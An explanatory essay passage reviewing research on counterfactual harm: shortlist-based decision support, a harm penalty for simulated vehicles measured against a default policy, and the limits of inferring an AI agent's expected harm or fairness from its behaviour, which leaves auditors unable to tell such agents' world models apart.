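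No experiment can verify this kind of monotonicity, just as none could for the loans. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption that experimenters can check: people are on average at least as accurate with a shorter list that contains the correct label. This assumption gives only bounds on the harm. Suppose that in 100 cases the shortlist omits the correct label six times, and people would have been right alone in four of those. The system harms people in those four cases. In the other 94, people would have been wrong alone in 20, so by the assumption they are wrong in at most 20 with the system. The system can't harm more people than it leaves with a wrong answer, so the harm is between 4% and 24%.

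The designers can instead control the upper bound, which is the sum of the certain harm and the merely possible harm. Longer shortlists omit the correct label less often, which reduces the certain harm, but they increase the number of cases in which harm is merely possible. There may be no length that keeps the total within the limit. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds was often large.

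The tests used 1,200 photographs with added noise, with 32,431 answers from people working alone and 194,407 answers from 2,751 people using shortlists. Under the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity, every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit. The designers therefore had to give up some accuracy to reduce harm, like a doctor who considers killing a patient worse than letting one die. A limit on average harm may also hide much more harm to some groups than to others.

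### Vehicles that can replay their luck

In reinforcement learning, designers often train a system to avoid certain events, such as collisions. If the system sometimes starts in a position where a collision is unavoidable, the training procedure can keep raising the penalty without preventing the collision, which makes learning unstable. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) instead penalised a simulated vehicle only for doing worse than a default policy, such as braking as hard as possible. The vehicle can always satisfy this rule by following the default, even when a collision is unavoidable.

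To compare the policies, Vaskov and colleagues let the default take over from a state the vehicle had reached, with the same random disturbances. They could do this because they assumed that the simulator records every disturbance. They note that any random process can be written as a fixed rule plus random noise. But as the city with walls showed, there may be several ways to do so, with the same probabilities but different answers about harm. So even a vehicle with a complete record of the disturbances needs the right rule for what the default would have done.

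They tested a rover on a track with uncertain grip and a lorry parking its trailer, each from 20,000 random starting positions. Some of their rules compared only averages with the default:

| Rule during training | Rover causes harm | Lorry causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the default on average over all starts | 6% | 23% |
| No worse on average from each state it reaches | 5% | 14% |
| No worse under the same disturbances, counting severity | 5% | 11% |
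| No worse under the same disturbances, counting only whether harm occurs | 2% | 17% |

The rule in the first row lets a vehicle offset collisions it causes by avoiding others that would have happened under the default. For the lorry, this more than doubled the harm compared with the best rule.

None of these policies is certified as harmless. The last two rules aimed at zero harm, but training only approached it. Vaskov and colleagues studied one vehicle at a time, with nobody else reacting to its choices. They leave multi-agent settings to future work and suggest these may need a different definition of harm, closer to the one by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern. Another driver might respond differently to braking than to swerving, and replaying the same disturbances wouldn't capture that difference.

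### What an AI system expects of its own actions

If people can't build a good enough world model, they might hope to infer one from an AI system that already makes good decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what such a system's behaviour can reveal. The paper treats the system as if it chose whatever has the highest expected utility in an internal causal model, and assumes that this model is right about the effects of each decision in the setting where people observe the system. A "belief" here is a probability that follows from this model, and doesn't imply consciousness.

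They ask how much harm the system expects a decision to cause, compared with a baseline. For outcomes that are either good or bad, this is the probability that the baseline would turn out well and the decision badly. This probability must lie within Tian and Pearl's bounds, calculated from the system's internal model instead of the world. (The theorem as printed uses the decision's probability of a good outcome where it should use the probability of a bad one, so it would put the harm at 100% if both actions always turned out well.) If the system knows the lottery's survival rates, the harm it expects from refusing a bakery's loan is therefore between 10% and 50%.

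Two systems that aim to keep as many bakeries open as possible, one using model A and the other model B, would both renew every loan. An auditor could watch them for years and not learn that the expected harm from a refusal is five times as high under one model as under the other. The systems might behave differently if they also avoided harm. Suppose each subtracts the expected harm of renewing, compared with refusing, from the expected survival rate. Renewal then scores 0.6 under model A and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under model B, while refusal scores 0.5 under both. The first system would renew and the second would refuse, but the auditor could interpret that difference only if she knew how heavily each system weighted harm.

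An auditor can learn even less about fairness from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the system expects that a person would have fared differently as a member of another group. If utility is measured from 0 to 1, observed behaviour leaves a range one unit wide for the expected difference, and that range always includes zero. An auditor could therefore never establish from behaviour alone that the system expects its decisions to be unfair.

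Bellot and colleagues conclude that the design of world models matters for safety. This conclusion supports the proposal to write the model down separately, where people can inspect it. An auditor could then see whether the bank's system uses model A or model B, but she would still have no data showing which is true of the bakeries.
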